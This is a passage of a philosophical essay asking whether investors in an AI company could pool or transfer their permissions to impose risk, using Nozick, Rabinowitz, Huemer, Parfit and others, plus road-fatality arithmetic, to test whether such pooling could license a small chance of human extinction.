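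Reason magazine's review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* applies Nozick's theory to a machine on its owner's land that will probably never explode but could destroy the whole neighbourhood. According to the review, Nozick holds that people may prohibit such risky acts if they compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. If investors who can easily invest elsewhere are not disadvantaged in this sense, then even this theory, which strongly protects private enterprise, would let the people whom the AI company endangers stop it without paying the investors anything.

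Governments can create permissions for specific amounts, such as the tradable pollution rights J. H. Dales proposed, but Nozick observes that someone must first decide centrally how much pollution to allow.

### Small risks that total a large one

Nozick takes seriously the possibility that many minor risks will add up to something people should not have to put up with. Each act may carry too little risk to frighten anyone, even though all of them together are frightening. If different people perform the acts, none of them is responsible for the fear, and stopping one of them would probably not reduce it. Nozick thinks there is a case for prohibiting the combination. But banning every act in it would be too strict, since some could continue without frightening anybody. Somebody has to choose which acts may continue, and without a government nobody is entitled to make that choice.

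This is already awkward for the investors, who need their separate permissions to add up to permission for the whole. Nozick thinks people may have good reason to stop the whole even when they have no reason to stop any one part.

For a single risky act, he lists three options. The first is to prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. The second is to permit it if the risk-taker compensates the people who get hurt. The third is to permit it if the risk-taker compensates everyone who was in danger, whether or not they got hurt.

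Nozick shows that people could turn the second and third options into each other. If everyone in danger receives a small payment, they can put the money into a fund for the actual victims. If only the victims' estates receive money, a person can sell the right to that payment while she is alive, and so be paid for bearing the risk. Like other forms of compensation, both arrangements fail for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on the fund and nobody would buy a right to money due only after the buyer's own death.

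That leaves prohibiting the product or paying everyone in advance. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick requires the victim's consent wherever due compensation is impossible, as it is when someone is killed. But he also suggests that if nothing can compensate for death, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who bears the risk of it.

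At the illustrative rate of $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, the company would owe eight billion people $80 billion, which a very large company might conceivably be able to pay. At the 2% risk that Aaronson would accept, it would owe each person $200,000, or $1.6 quadrillion in total, which is more than ten years of world output. Even this is probably too low, because people who accept $10 for a tiny chance of death would want a much higher rate for a large one.

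Nozick finds Fried's risk pool less fair than this third option of paying people for each risk. But those payments would be enormously expensive to administer, because someone would have to work out who had endangered whom and collect the money. The pool is therefore a second-best scheme, and Nozick says that any such scheme will involve "constant minor unfairness and classes of major ones". His example is children who die in accidents before they are old enough to impose comparable risks on anyone. He adds that it hardly helps them that every adult faced the same danger as a child.

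Both parts of this criticism apply more strongly to the company than to ordinary drivers. A driver could not find and pay everyone she passes. The company would be the only payer, and its one product endangers everyone equally, so it would not need to work out who had endangered whom, although getting the money to eight billion people would still be difficult. If the product killed everyone, every child alive would be in the position of the children in Nozick's example.

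### Risk-takers who limit one another

Nozick would allow one kind of pooling. The independents who punish people by unreliable methods could agree to share out a limited number of rights to continue, perhaps by lottery, and perhaps with permission to sell them. Suppose there are a hundred independents and the danger becomes unacceptable when more than sixty are active. They could draw lots for sixty permits, and the forty losers would have to stop or buy a permit from a winner.

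The independents' scheme somewhat resembles the investors' proposal, since in both, people with separate permissions to endanger others agree to redistribute them. But the independents' scheme reduces the danger, because all hundred were free to act before and forty have now stopped. The investors' pool at best leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, and raises it if the investors keep driving.

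Each permit also covers only one kind of act. A rich independent who bought all sixty could read tea leaves about sixty suspects, but the permits would not give him a right to run a small risk of burning down the town, even if the expected harm were the same.

Outsiders have no complaint about the lottery either. Locke thought any number of people could form a political society without asking anyone else, because this "injures not the freedom of the rest". The lottery meets that condition because it makes everyone else safer, but the investors' pool meets it only if strangers are no worse off facing one company than facing ten million drivers.

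Locke himself gives a reason to doubt that they are. He writes in section 137 that it is much worse to be exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than to that of 100,000 separate men. The commander is no more likely than anyone else to have good intentions, but he has 100,000 times the force to carry out bad ones. The same goes for mistakes. One careless driver among ten million can do only limited damage, and the others do not have to repeat her error, but the company's managers have the whole pool at their disposal when they make one.

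Nozick points out that even the independents' scheme has a weakness, because each independent does best if he stays out while the others limit themselves. They will probably stop a little short of the danger level, which leaves him room to act. If he takes the total over the limit, it is unclear why the others should be entitled to stop him in particular. AI companies that agreed to limit their combined risk would face the same problem with a rival that refused to join, unless the rival's product was dangerous enough on its own to be prohibited.

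### Problems that arise only in groups

It seems wrong that nobody could stop the independent who stays out, and this casts some doubt on Nozick's claim that groups never gain new rights. Rabinowitz (1977), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that the claim is mistaken. He calls a problem about the use of force *emergent* if it does not arise in the simple cases Nozick starts from, where one person confronts another with no government or shared rules. The accumulation of small risks is an example.

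Rabinowitz traces Nozick's position to two principles. The *force principle* holds that the state may use force only where a person acting alone, without a state, could have used it. The *independence principle* holds that people may forcibly stop an act only if it is serious enough apart from what others are independently doing. Together, the principles imply that nobody may forcibly stop a large danger that consists of many small ones.

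To show how odd this is, Rabinowitz imagines a man whose factories together cause his neighbours to live in fear. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick would count running the factories as one activity and let the neighbours demand that the man reduce the danger or close down. The man then sells each factory to a different buyer. The neighbours are in as much danger as before, but they have lost their protection because no single factory is dangerous enough to prohibit.

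The example counts against the investors when it is reversed, even on Nozick's principles. Suppose that the separate owners merge their factories into one company. The neighbours had to tolerate the risks from the separate factories, but they may now stop the merged activity, so the owners have lost a permission by merging. In the same way, the investors would be exchanging ten million lifetimes of driving, which nobody may prohibit, for one enterprise that people might well be entitled to prohibit.

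Rabinowitz can find no good argument for either principle. Nozick's basic ideas, such as that no person is a resource for others, do not settle a dispute in which each side would be better off if the other did not exist. A presumption in favour of liberty might settle it, but only by ignoring the burden that the extra danger puts on other people. Rabinowitz adds that Nozick seems to give up both principles in places, such as when he discusses how to put right generations of injustice. So someone who wants to refute the transfer version can't just assert that groups have no rights beyond those of their members.

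Rabinowitz's doctoral thesis of the same title (1978) proposes an alternative. Accumulated risk is a problem for everyone in an area, and most of them both create and bear risks. They need public rules about which risky acts to allow, and fair procedures, probably democratic ones, for choosing who makes and enforces the rules. In the earlier article, he suggests an example of a system of rules, without claiming that it is the best answer. The system should compensate people who are injured by risky acts and people who are seriously disadvantaged by prohibitions, be impartially enforced, and, within those limits, do as much good as possible.

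Under such a system, a public body could allow one factory to operate and close another, which no private person could do. If Rabinowitz is right, a group can hold a right that none of its members has, and Nozick's test is too strict. I find the factory example persuasive enough that the rest of the argument should not depend on Nozick's test.

 

The new rights that emerge in this way are mostly rights to limit danger. One source for them is the principle of fairness, which Nozick takes from H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls and considers as a possible exception to his own view. Under this principle, people who restrain themselves in a fair scheme that benefits everyone have a right that others who benefit do the same. Nozick rejects it, using the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He argues that a man who has enjoyed 138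 days of it does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, and that someone may not throw a book into your house and then demand that you pay for it.

Rabinowitz replies that the principle need only be limited to schemes whose purpose is to protect people's rights from harm. Under that limit, the entertainers and the book-thrower have no claim on anybody, but people who have cut back their own risky activities may require their neighbours to do the same.

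An AI company could not use this repaired principle to make strangers bear more risk. It would have to use something like the original and argue that people who enjoy the benefits of AI must accept the danger that comes with them. The company would then be like the book-thrower, because it has given people something they did not ask for and wants them to accept a chance of death in return.

### Whether shareholders could decide for everyone

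Some philosophers think that groups can acquire rights more easily than this. *States' rights as group rights* argues that a group can have moral rights if it has a formal procedure for making decisions. This leads to an apparent paradox, because whatever gives a state its rights would also give them to any organised minority. A company with a board, annual meetings and rules for counting votes also seems to qualify.

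But a procedure can settle what a group will do without settling what it may do to other people. A chess club can vote to raise its fees, but a vote doesn't entitle it to hold tournaments in a neighbour's house without the neighbour's consent. So even if the company has some rights that its shareholders lack, we would need a further argument to show that a right to endanger strangers is one of them.

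Rabinowitz's reasons for wanting a procedure suggest that a shareholders' meeting could not supply that argument. He thinks people naturally apply shared principles in their own favour, and that a vote and a public hearing give everyone else some protection against this. At a shareholders' meeting, the people who expect to profit have the votes, and most of the people in danger have none. Investors also usually get votes in proportion to their shares, so the richest have the most say. Rabinowitz wants the members of a society to deal with one another on the basis of principle rather than power, and a shareholders' vote is much closer to the latter.

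The company might reply that anyone can buy a share and vote, but many of the people in danger could not afford to, and those who bought new shares to vote against the product would be helping to pay for it. Rabinowitz makes a related complaint about Nozick's protection agencies, which is that a dominant agency could offer people outrageous terms and leave those who refused with very little protection. On Nozick's view, anyone who accepted would have done so voluntarily and could not call the terms unjust. Strangers who bought shares because they had no other way to influence a risk to their lives would have agreed to the company's procedure in much the same sense.

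A legislature is a better candidate. If a parliament licensed the product after a public debate, many of the people in danger would at least have had a vote in electing its members. But Rabinowitz wants a procedure for everyone in the area a risk affects, and an extinction risk affects the whole Earth. Locke also holds that a majority can bind only people who have joined its society. One country's licence would therefore leave foreigners with the same complaint as before.

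The world has no common legislature, and Nozick would probably regard that as one of the inconveniences of living without a common government. Rabinowitz thinks that when people need public rules to deal with a danger, each has a duty to do a fair share in setting up just procedures for making those rules. On that view, the company cannot treat the lack of a worldwide procedure as permission to go ahead.

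This may seem too demanding. Airlines carry infectious diseases between countries, yet there was never a worldwide vote on air travel. A more modest standard might accept an agreement among governments that together represent most of the people at risk. Such an agreement might give the company authority that no individual could give it. But the governments would be acting for the people at risk, and their authority would not depend on whether the company's investors had given up driving.

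## Whether permitted risks stay permitted when combined

The retired teacher in the contribution version claims only that if each of the ten million purchases is permissible, so is the risk they add up to. Her claim does not require a group to have rights that its members lack.

Someone who may do A and may do B is not always permitted to do both. A dinner guest may drink a bottle of wine, and he may drive himself home, but he may not do both. Logicians count an act as permitted if at least one acceptable course of events includes it. The guest could acceptably drink and take a taxi, or stay sober and drive, but no acceptable course of events includes both the wine and the driving.

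The teacher could reply that the guest's permissions were conditional all along, since he may drive only if he hasn't been drinking. In a similar example from Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but if she cuts both, it explodes. Huemer thinks permissions do combine when they don't depend on each other in this way. If someone may do A whether or not they do B, and may do B whether or not they do A, then they may do both. He calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

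The teacher can rely on this principle if it also holds for acts by different people and if she is entitled to buy her shares however many other people buy theirs. But someone who thinks the company may not run its risk can accept Huemer's principle and conclude instead that at least some of the ten million permissions depended on what the other shareholders did.

### Limits on risk

The teacher's best reason for thinking her permission is unconditional is that her part of the risk falls below any sensible limit. Suppose nobody may do anything with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, whatever good it would do. Two independent acts that each carry a 4% chance are both within this limit. But a person who does both has a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, because the chance of killing none is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%.

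The shareholders' portions are parts of a single risk, so they add up to exactly one in a million. Any limit between one in ten trillion and one in a million would therefore allow each purchase but prohibit the combined risk.

Huemer discusses theories on which some acts are wrong regardless of their benefits, and killing everyone on Earth is as plausible an example as any. Such a theory must also say how probable it has to be that an act is of the prohibited kind before the act is wrong. The theory can hardly avoid setting a limit somewhere between zero and certainty, because nobody would be permitted to do anything if any chance were too much, and almost nothing is certain enough for a prohibition that required certainty to apply. But with such a limit, two acts can each be permissible although the pair is not.

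The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the best-known example, which comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You accept a theory on which you should kill deliberate attackers but must never kill people who are a danger by accident. You don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately. Each has an independent probability *p* of being innocent, so the probability that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*².

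If *p* is 4% and the limit is 5%, the theory permits you to shoot each skier but prohibits shooting both. You could try to avoid this by judging each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That single shot has a 7.84% chance of killing someone innocent, so the theory prohibits it, even though the number of bullets can hardly matter to the skiers.

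In the same way, it can hardly matter to the people a company endangers whether one cheque or ten million paid for the work.

### Separate victims

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit applies to each possible victim separately. Each skier can complain only of the 4% chance that you will wrongly kill him, which is within the limit. No one can complain of the 7.84% chance that you will wrongly kill at least one of them, because the two skiers do not make up a third person who bears that risk. On their view, you may shoot them both, with one bullet or two. The reply also helps explain why a country may have criminal courts even though they are almost certain to convict some innocent people each year. Any particular innocent person runs only a small risk of being convicted.

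This view does not help the teacher, because all ten million purchases endanger the same people, whereas your two shots endanger different skiers. Jones, who lives near the road, bears a one-in-ten-trillion risk from each shareholder, including the teacher. These risks all fall on him, so even on this view he can complain of the total. Huemer raises the general objection that two acts can each put someone at a risk just under the limit and together take him over it. He admits that such cases are rarer than cases with different victims, but a share offering by a company that might kill everyone would be one of them.

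The reply could help the company in another way. If complaints do not add up across victims, only the one-in-a-million risk to each person counts, and it does not matter that the product endangers eight billion people.

Huemer has an example that makes this hard to believe. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and he can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it would take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and then destroy that city, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, since each person in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

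In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) gives a case with a much smaller risk to each person. City officials tell you that if you drive your car now, you will release a virus that will travel round the world until it reaches and kills the one person who is not immune. Any given person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion, far less than the danger your passengers face on an ordinary trip, but you still may not drive to the shop for running shoes.

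The company's product would expose each person to about 7,000 times that risk. But the company has a better reason than running shoes, and its product will very probably kill nobody, whereas the virus is almost certain to kill someone. The virus case therefore shows that a very small risk to each person is not enough to make an act permissible, though it does not show that the company must stop.

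### Running totals

A limit on risk could also apply to a person's running total. Once you have shot the first skier, a second shot would take your total over 5%, so you may not fire it. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if each jury convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the total over millions of trials would far exceed it. If jurors had to count the risks imposed by other juries, the standard of proof would rise with every trial in the country, but if they counted only their own, a juror who had sat on earlier cases would need stronger evidence than a new one.

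With a running total and a limit of one in ten million, the first million shareholders could buy and the other nine million could not. That seems less absurd than the result for the juries. If a lift holds ten people, the eleventh can be refused a place even though she weighs no more than the first. But if the teacher's permission works like a place in a lift, it depends on how many people have already bought, and she can't establish it by pointing out how little risk she adds.

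Huemer himself would give up absolute prohibitions. On his view, the reason against killing an innocent person has a large but finite weight *W*, and a probability *p* of killing one gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. This removes the paradox, because splitting a risk into equal parts also splits the benefit needed to justify it. One ten-millionth of the good the company's work does justifies one ten-millionth of the risk if, and only if, all of the good justifies all of the risk. The teacher wanted to infer that the company may go ahead from the permissibility of her share of the work, but she would have to show that the company may go ahead before she could conclude that her share is permissible.

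Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the trouble with limits is quite general. It affects any theory that prohibits an act once its riskiness passes a fixed level, whether the theory measures riskiness by probability, by expected harm or in some other way. Such a theory cannot do all of the following:

- give a verdict on every act
- permit some risky acts
- prohibit some acts that are not certain to do wrong
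- give the same verdict on morally equivalent acts, however someone describes them.

The proof relies on enough permitted risks, taken together, having the same prospects as a risk the theory prohibits. A defender of limits could say that there is one correct level at which to describe what people do, so a sequence of acts never counts as equivalent to a single act. Lee-Stronach warns that this may be ad hoc. The teacher would have to say that the correct level is the single purchase, and her only apparent reason for choosing it is that it gives the answer she wants.

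Other theories avoid the contradiction by dropping the fixed limit. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue that people who believe in absolute prohibitions can use ordinary expected utility theory if they put a ceiling on the value of doing good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Nobody may then do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but people may take a risk of up to 10% of killing one if doing so saves enough lives.

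A ceiling can make two acts permissible separately but impermissible together. Suppose that one act saves enough people to be worth 90 units, and that its 8% chance of killing someone innocent counts for 80 units against it. It is worth doing. The risk from a second act just like it also counts for 80 against, but because of the ceiling the benefits of both acts together are worth only, say, 99. The two risks together count for 160 against, so nobody should do both. This doesn't contradict Huemer's principle, because the second act is justified only for someone who has not done the first.

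If the benefits of AI have a ceiling of this kind, the teacher cannot infer the value of ten million investments from the value of one considered alone.

### Judging a course of action

Tenenbaum thinks that a series of acts can be impermissible even if each act in it is permissible, a result that Jackson and Smith thought absurd. His reason is that carrying out the series is itself something a person does.

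He imagines taking his dog to work at a large corporation where one colleague, he doesn't know which, is allergic to dogs. She would be in danger only if the lift broke down with her and the dog inside, which is so unlikely that he may bring the dog. Then the corporation makes him the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but he now spends all day in the lift, and if he always has the dog with him, his colleague will probably have an attack sooner or later. He may still bring the dog very occasionally. If she had an attack then, he could honestly tell her it was a tragic coincidence, which he could not do if he had brought the dog every day.

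Splitting up a risk also doesn't make it easier to justify. Tenenbaum may not fire a revolver once at Mary with bullets in four of its six chambers. Firing six revolvers at her with one bullet in each is no more permissible, since the chance of hitting her is almost the same (66.5% instead of 66.7%). The same is true of firing 220 guns that each have 200 chambers and one bullet, although each shot carries a risk of only half a percent.

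Tenenbaum adds that the wrongness of a series sometimes "trickles down" to the acts in it, when there is no point in doing one of them unless one means to go on. A dog owner has a reason to bring his dog in on a single day, but nobody goes to war just to fire at the enemy occasionally. Buying shares is more like going to war, because the teacher's few hundred dollars would not build anything by themselves, and her dividends depend on other people having paid for the rest. So if the whole project is wrong, her purchase seems to be the sort of act that would be wrong too.

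Tenenbaum's view allows that some combinations may be permissible. He thinks that setting up a system of criminal justice is a different act from holding a trial, and that different rules may apply to it. A defender could say the same about setting up an AI company. Road traffic is an even better example for the defender, because a country's drivers are certain to kill people every year and almost nobody concludes that they must all stop driving. But as Hansson's condition suggests, the case for allowing road traffic depends on the benefits and rules of the whole system, not on the claim that each journey is permissible.

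The teacher might object that Tenenbaum's lift operator performs the whole series himself, while she makes one purchase and has never met the other shareholders. It would be odd to say she has adopted a policy of buying ten million people's shares.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even when different people perform those acts.

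In Parfit's example, as the New Statesman retells it, a torturer turns a dial from one to 1,000 and puts his victim in agony. In the next version, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step, which is too little for anyone to feel. By the end of the day, all the victims are in agony. Each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse, but Parfit thinks they all acted wrongly.

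The torturers are worse than the teacher because they mean to cause pain and are certain to succeed. But their excuse, which is a bad one, is very much like hers.

Philosophers disagree about why it is bad to contribute to a harm that many people cause together. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts with an easy case where a factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he had not released the poison. When thousands of people contribute to a harm, it is much harder to say that any one of them made a difference. Kagan answers that there must be points at which one more contribution makes things worse, and that each person's contribution has some chance of reaching such a point.

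Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on the farm, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so each customer adds one on average. The same reasoning leaves the teacher's share of the risk unchanged. If the company needs a certain sum before it can build its product, she has perhaps one chance in ten million of supplying the dollar that brings the total to that sum. Multiplying this by the product's one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives a risk of one in ten trillion.

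Julia Nefsky doubts that this always works. A victim's pain may get worse gradually without any single step making it worse, just as grains of sand become a heap without any one grain making the difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that some acts have no chance of making a difference. Others have a chance so small that for practical purposes they won't make one, and here Nefsky cites Mark Budolfson's work on slack in supply chains. If a shop throws away unsold chickens every night, it may order the same number whether or not I buy one. A popular share offering may have similar slack, since someone else would probably have bought the teacher's shares if she had not.

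*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post replying to Nefsky and others, compares the slack with the number of people who might act on their consciences. Suppose an offering could lose 100,000 buyers and still raise all the money it needs. If only 50,000 people have scruples, they would achieve nothing even if they all refused to buy, so it isn't surprising that one of them achieves nothing. If 200,000 people have scruples, they could stop the project together, so none of them can be very confident that her own refusal would be useless. An individual can therefore be very confident that her refusal would be useless only when the whole group's would be too.

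This seems a good reply for most investors. It is less clear that it works for the torturers, because Nefsky's objection there was that no step makes the pain worse, not that the crucial step is hard to find. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons.

Nefsky also considers torturers who each get a noticeable benefit from pressing the button, which makes their situation more like that of shareholders. Suppose each torturer receives ten dollars. Each can say that he gained something real and that nobody felt the effect of his press. But together the presses produce ten thousand dollars and leave a thousand people in agony. If that is a terrible bargain overall, it is hard to believe that every press was a good one.

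Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that the core of a solution has to explain how a person's act matters as a means to the outcome, and that it isn't enough to say she took part in a harmful group. Nefsky does not mean this to excuse the torturers, and proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this proposal fails by Nefsky's own standards. So there is still no agreed account of what each torturer does wrong.

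But the contribution version needs more than the lack of an agreed account. It depends on inferring that the purchases are innocent together because each is innocent alone, and neither Kagan nor Nefsky reasons that way about the torturers. Both take it as obvious that the thousand torturers together do something terrible, and they disagree about how to connect this to what each torturer does.

Frank Jackson argues in "Group Morality" (1987) that a group can act wrongly even when each member acts rightly, given what the others are doing. Suppose a line of cars is going much too fast in fog. A driver who braked alone would cause a pile-up, so each driver is right to keep going, but together they ought to slow down. If Jackson is right, the teacher may be blameless even if the company has no permission to impose its risk.

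The same follows if her purchase makes no difference because someone else would have bought the shares. She then adds nothing to the danger, so she needs no permission to impose a risk. The company does add to the danger, and it cannot get permission to do so from ten million people who say they had no effect on it.

### Whose choice it is

A torturer who presses his button sees one step on the dial, whereas the person who built the machine sees a thousand people in agony. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) discusses how much this difference in viewpoint matters for machines that decide on people's behalf, such as self-driving cars. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*: a car might act for a *low-level agent*, such as its owner, who cares about this journey, or for a *high-level agent*, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, who controls the behavior of many cars.

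The two viewpoints can lead to different choices under risk. A driver may reasonably refuse a gamble that is favorable on average but might turn out badly today. A manufacturer whose cars face the same gamble a million times will almost certainly get better results by having them always take it. So Thoma argues that high-level agents should make their machines *risk neutral*, meaning that they choose by the average outcome and give no extra weight to avoiding bad ones. Machines that act for individual owners should be able to be as cautious as their owners.

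Investors are like the owners of the cars, and the company's managers are like the manufacturer. The managers decide whether to build a product that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. No investor makes that decision by buying a share, and the teacher decides only whether to spend a few hundred dollars. Thoma observes that it is usually appropriate to look at a choice from a particular person's viewpoint because the choice is that person's responsibility. By that standard, the managers cannot defend their decision by describing it as ten million small ones.

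Thoma gives some reasons for taking the low-level view. When people reasonably disagree about ethics, letting each person decide may be fairer than imposing one answer on everyone. For this reason, some philosophers want car owners to choose their own cars' ethical settings. But this argument works best for decisions that are people's own to make, and it does not give investors a right to decide how much danger Jones should live with.

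Individuals may also do badly when each decides alone. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that car owners might each choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. The teacher could be in this position. Her own purchase hardly affects her safety, but the other 9,999,999 purchases put her and her family at a one-in-a-million risk. She might well prefer that nobody bought the shares, even if she would rather buy than be the only person who refused.

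The manufacturer's case for risk neutrality doesn't automatically apply to the managers either. The manufacturer can accept some bad outcomes because the good ones will almost certainly outnumber them over a million journeys. But if a product killed everyone, there would be no later cases to make up for it.

### One release after another

AI companies do make similar decisions many times, because each keeps releasing new models, so Häggström's warning about Aaronson's 2% applies to them. Aaronson accepts that risk for continued AI development as a whole, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other threats to its survival. A company that allowed itself 2% for each new model would use up the whole amount on its first release, and its rivals could claim the same allowance for theirs.

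The chance of survival would be 49% after 35 such releases and 13% after a hundred. These figures assume that the risks are independent, and the real risks might not be. A run of harmless releases could be evidence that the methods for controlling the models work, in which case later releases would be safer than the figures suggest. But the later models would also be more capable, which could make them more dangerous.

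A company could go wrong here without breaking its own rule. When it considers the 35th release, the first 34 have not killed everyone, and the remaining risk seems to be only 2%. Tenenbaum's lift operator could reason the same way before each ride. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700, and the companies would have to take account of one another's releases.

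Huemer thought it absurd for one jury's standard of proof to depend on what other juries had done. AI releases differ from jury trials because every release that risks extinction endangers the same eight billion people, whereas juries try different defendants. Aaronson accepts the risk because AI might save humanity from its other dangers, but this reason does not get stronger with each release. If 35 models together save humanity from those dangers, that benefit has to justify their combined 51% chance of causing extinction.

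## What the sums come to

Suppose that permission is an amount of risk after all, and that people can pool and transfer their amounts. If ten million investors gave up driving for a year and transferred to a company the risk they would have imposed, we could calculate how large a risk of catastrophe the company would be permitted to impose.

### A year of driving

The United States had 240 million licensed drivers in 2024, who covered 13,735 miles each on average, according to *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (FHWA 2026), a report by the Federal Highway Administration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) puts road deaths in the same year at 39,254 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. That makes

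39,254 ÷ 240,000,000 ≈ 0.000164 deaths per driver per year,

or about one death for every 6,100 drivers. The latest figures are slightly lower. NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, and its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 for the first half of 2026, which is 2.5% fewer than a year earlier.

Even the lower figures favor the investors, because they overstate the risk that drivers are permitted to impose on others. They include people killed by drunk drivers, who had no permission to drive drunk, and drivers who killed only themselves. Over sixty years, the 2024 rate comes to about one death per hundred drivers, roughly twelve times the 1 in 1,250 assumed for the imaginary shareholders in the transfer version.

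A product with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive carries 80 million expected deaths, or 8 for each of the ten million investors. To offset her share, an investor would have to give up about 49,000 years of driving (8 ÷ 0.000164). If all ten million investors gave up one year each, they would offset 1,636 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 4.9 million chance of killing everyone.

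A company with more investors could cover more:

| Investors | Expected deaths covered by one year of driving each | Equivalent chance of killing everyone | Years of driving each must give up to cover a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,636 | 1 in 4.9 million | 49,000 |
| 1 billion | 164,000 | 1 in 49,000 | 490 |
| 8 billion | 1.3 million | 1 in 6,100 | 61 |

The last row shows the largest possible pool, which is everyone on Earth. If they all invested, including infants and people who have never driven, each would have to give up 61 years of driving at the American rate, which is about as long as anybody drives. That would cover a 1% risk once, and they would have no driving left to give up for the company's next product or for its rivals.

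Pooling works better for the much safer product imagined at the start, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Its 8,000 expected deaths are about as many as would be expected from five years of driving by each of the ten million investors, and many people could give up that much driving. So the arithmetic limits the transfer version to products with a risk far below the 1% or 2% that people discuss for frontier AI, but does not defeat it on its own.

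The limit also depends, oddly, on road safety. American road deaths fell by 14% between 2022 and 2025, from 42,721 to an estimated 36,640. If the company's allowance depends on how many people drivers kill, it shrank by the same proportion, although the company's product was as dangerous as before. The company could restore its allowance by finding investors in a country with more dangerous roads. It is hard to believe that strangers' claims against an AI company depend on how safe the roads are where its investors live.

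### The danger to each person

A defender could instead compare the risks to each person. FHWA counts 71 licensed drivers for every 100 residents, which implies a population of about 338 million, so an American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about 1 in 8,600. A 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone is 86 times as high. But the yearly road risk adds up to about 0.9% over an eighty-year life. On this comparison, the company's product is about as dangerous to Jones as the lifetime risk from traffic that he already tolerates.

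This figure and the 49,000 years of driving describe the same product, though this one sounds much better for the company. All the country's drivers together take eighty years to expose Jones to a 0.9% risk, and the company exposes him to slightly more with one decision. If one driver endangers all Americans equally, a year of her driving adds about 1 in 2 trillion to Jones's chance of dying. An investor who supplies one ten-millionth of a 1% risk adds 1 in a billion, which is about 2,000 times as much. The investor also adds that risk for eight billion people rather than 338 million, which is 24 times as many, and 2,000 times 24 is roughly 49,000.

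Jones also gets a lifetime of transport in return for the risk he already bears, so his accepting that risk is no reason to think he would accept a second one of the same size from a single company.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation ignores benefits on both sides. Driving gets people to work and to hospital, and the company's product might prevent more deaths than the 80 million it can be expected to cause. A defender may fairly object to this, but if the benefits justify the risk, the company doesn't need to appeal to the investors' years of driving.

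It also ignores people who have not been born. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as ours, ten million investors driving for a year impose only as many expected deaths as about a 1 in 6 trillion chance of extinction. Häggström now thinks counting future people is a detour, because an AI that kills everybody alive is bad enough. He also points out that Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies, would make even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction equivalent to trillions of deaths, which would rule out even crossing a street. Counting only the living avoids this difficulty but makes the company's risk look smaller than many people think it is.

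### One large risk in place of many small ones

If ten million people drive for a year and their accidents are independent, about 1,636 people will die. The actual number will differ from the average by around √1,636, or 40, so in nineteen years out of twenty it will lie between about 1,550 and 1,720. (Some crashes kill several people at once, which makes the real total a little less steady.)

A company with a 1 in 4.9 million chance each year of killing everyone has the same average of 1,636 deaths a year, but in any given year it kills either nobody or all eight billion people. The standard deviation is 40 deaths for the drivers and 3.6 million for the company.

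Hospitals can plan for predictable deaths, insurers can set premiums for them, and engineers can study this year's crashes to prevent some of next year's. But nobody could learn from the company's one fatal accident.

Over a thousand years, the drivers would be certain to kill people, about 1.6 million of them, while the company would have a 99.98% chance of never hurting anybody. A person who cared only about the most likely result would choose the company.

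In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same average number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. A *catastrophe-averse* person prefers the narrower spread, a *catastrophe-accepting* person prefers the wider one, and a *catastrophe-neutral* person cares only about the average.

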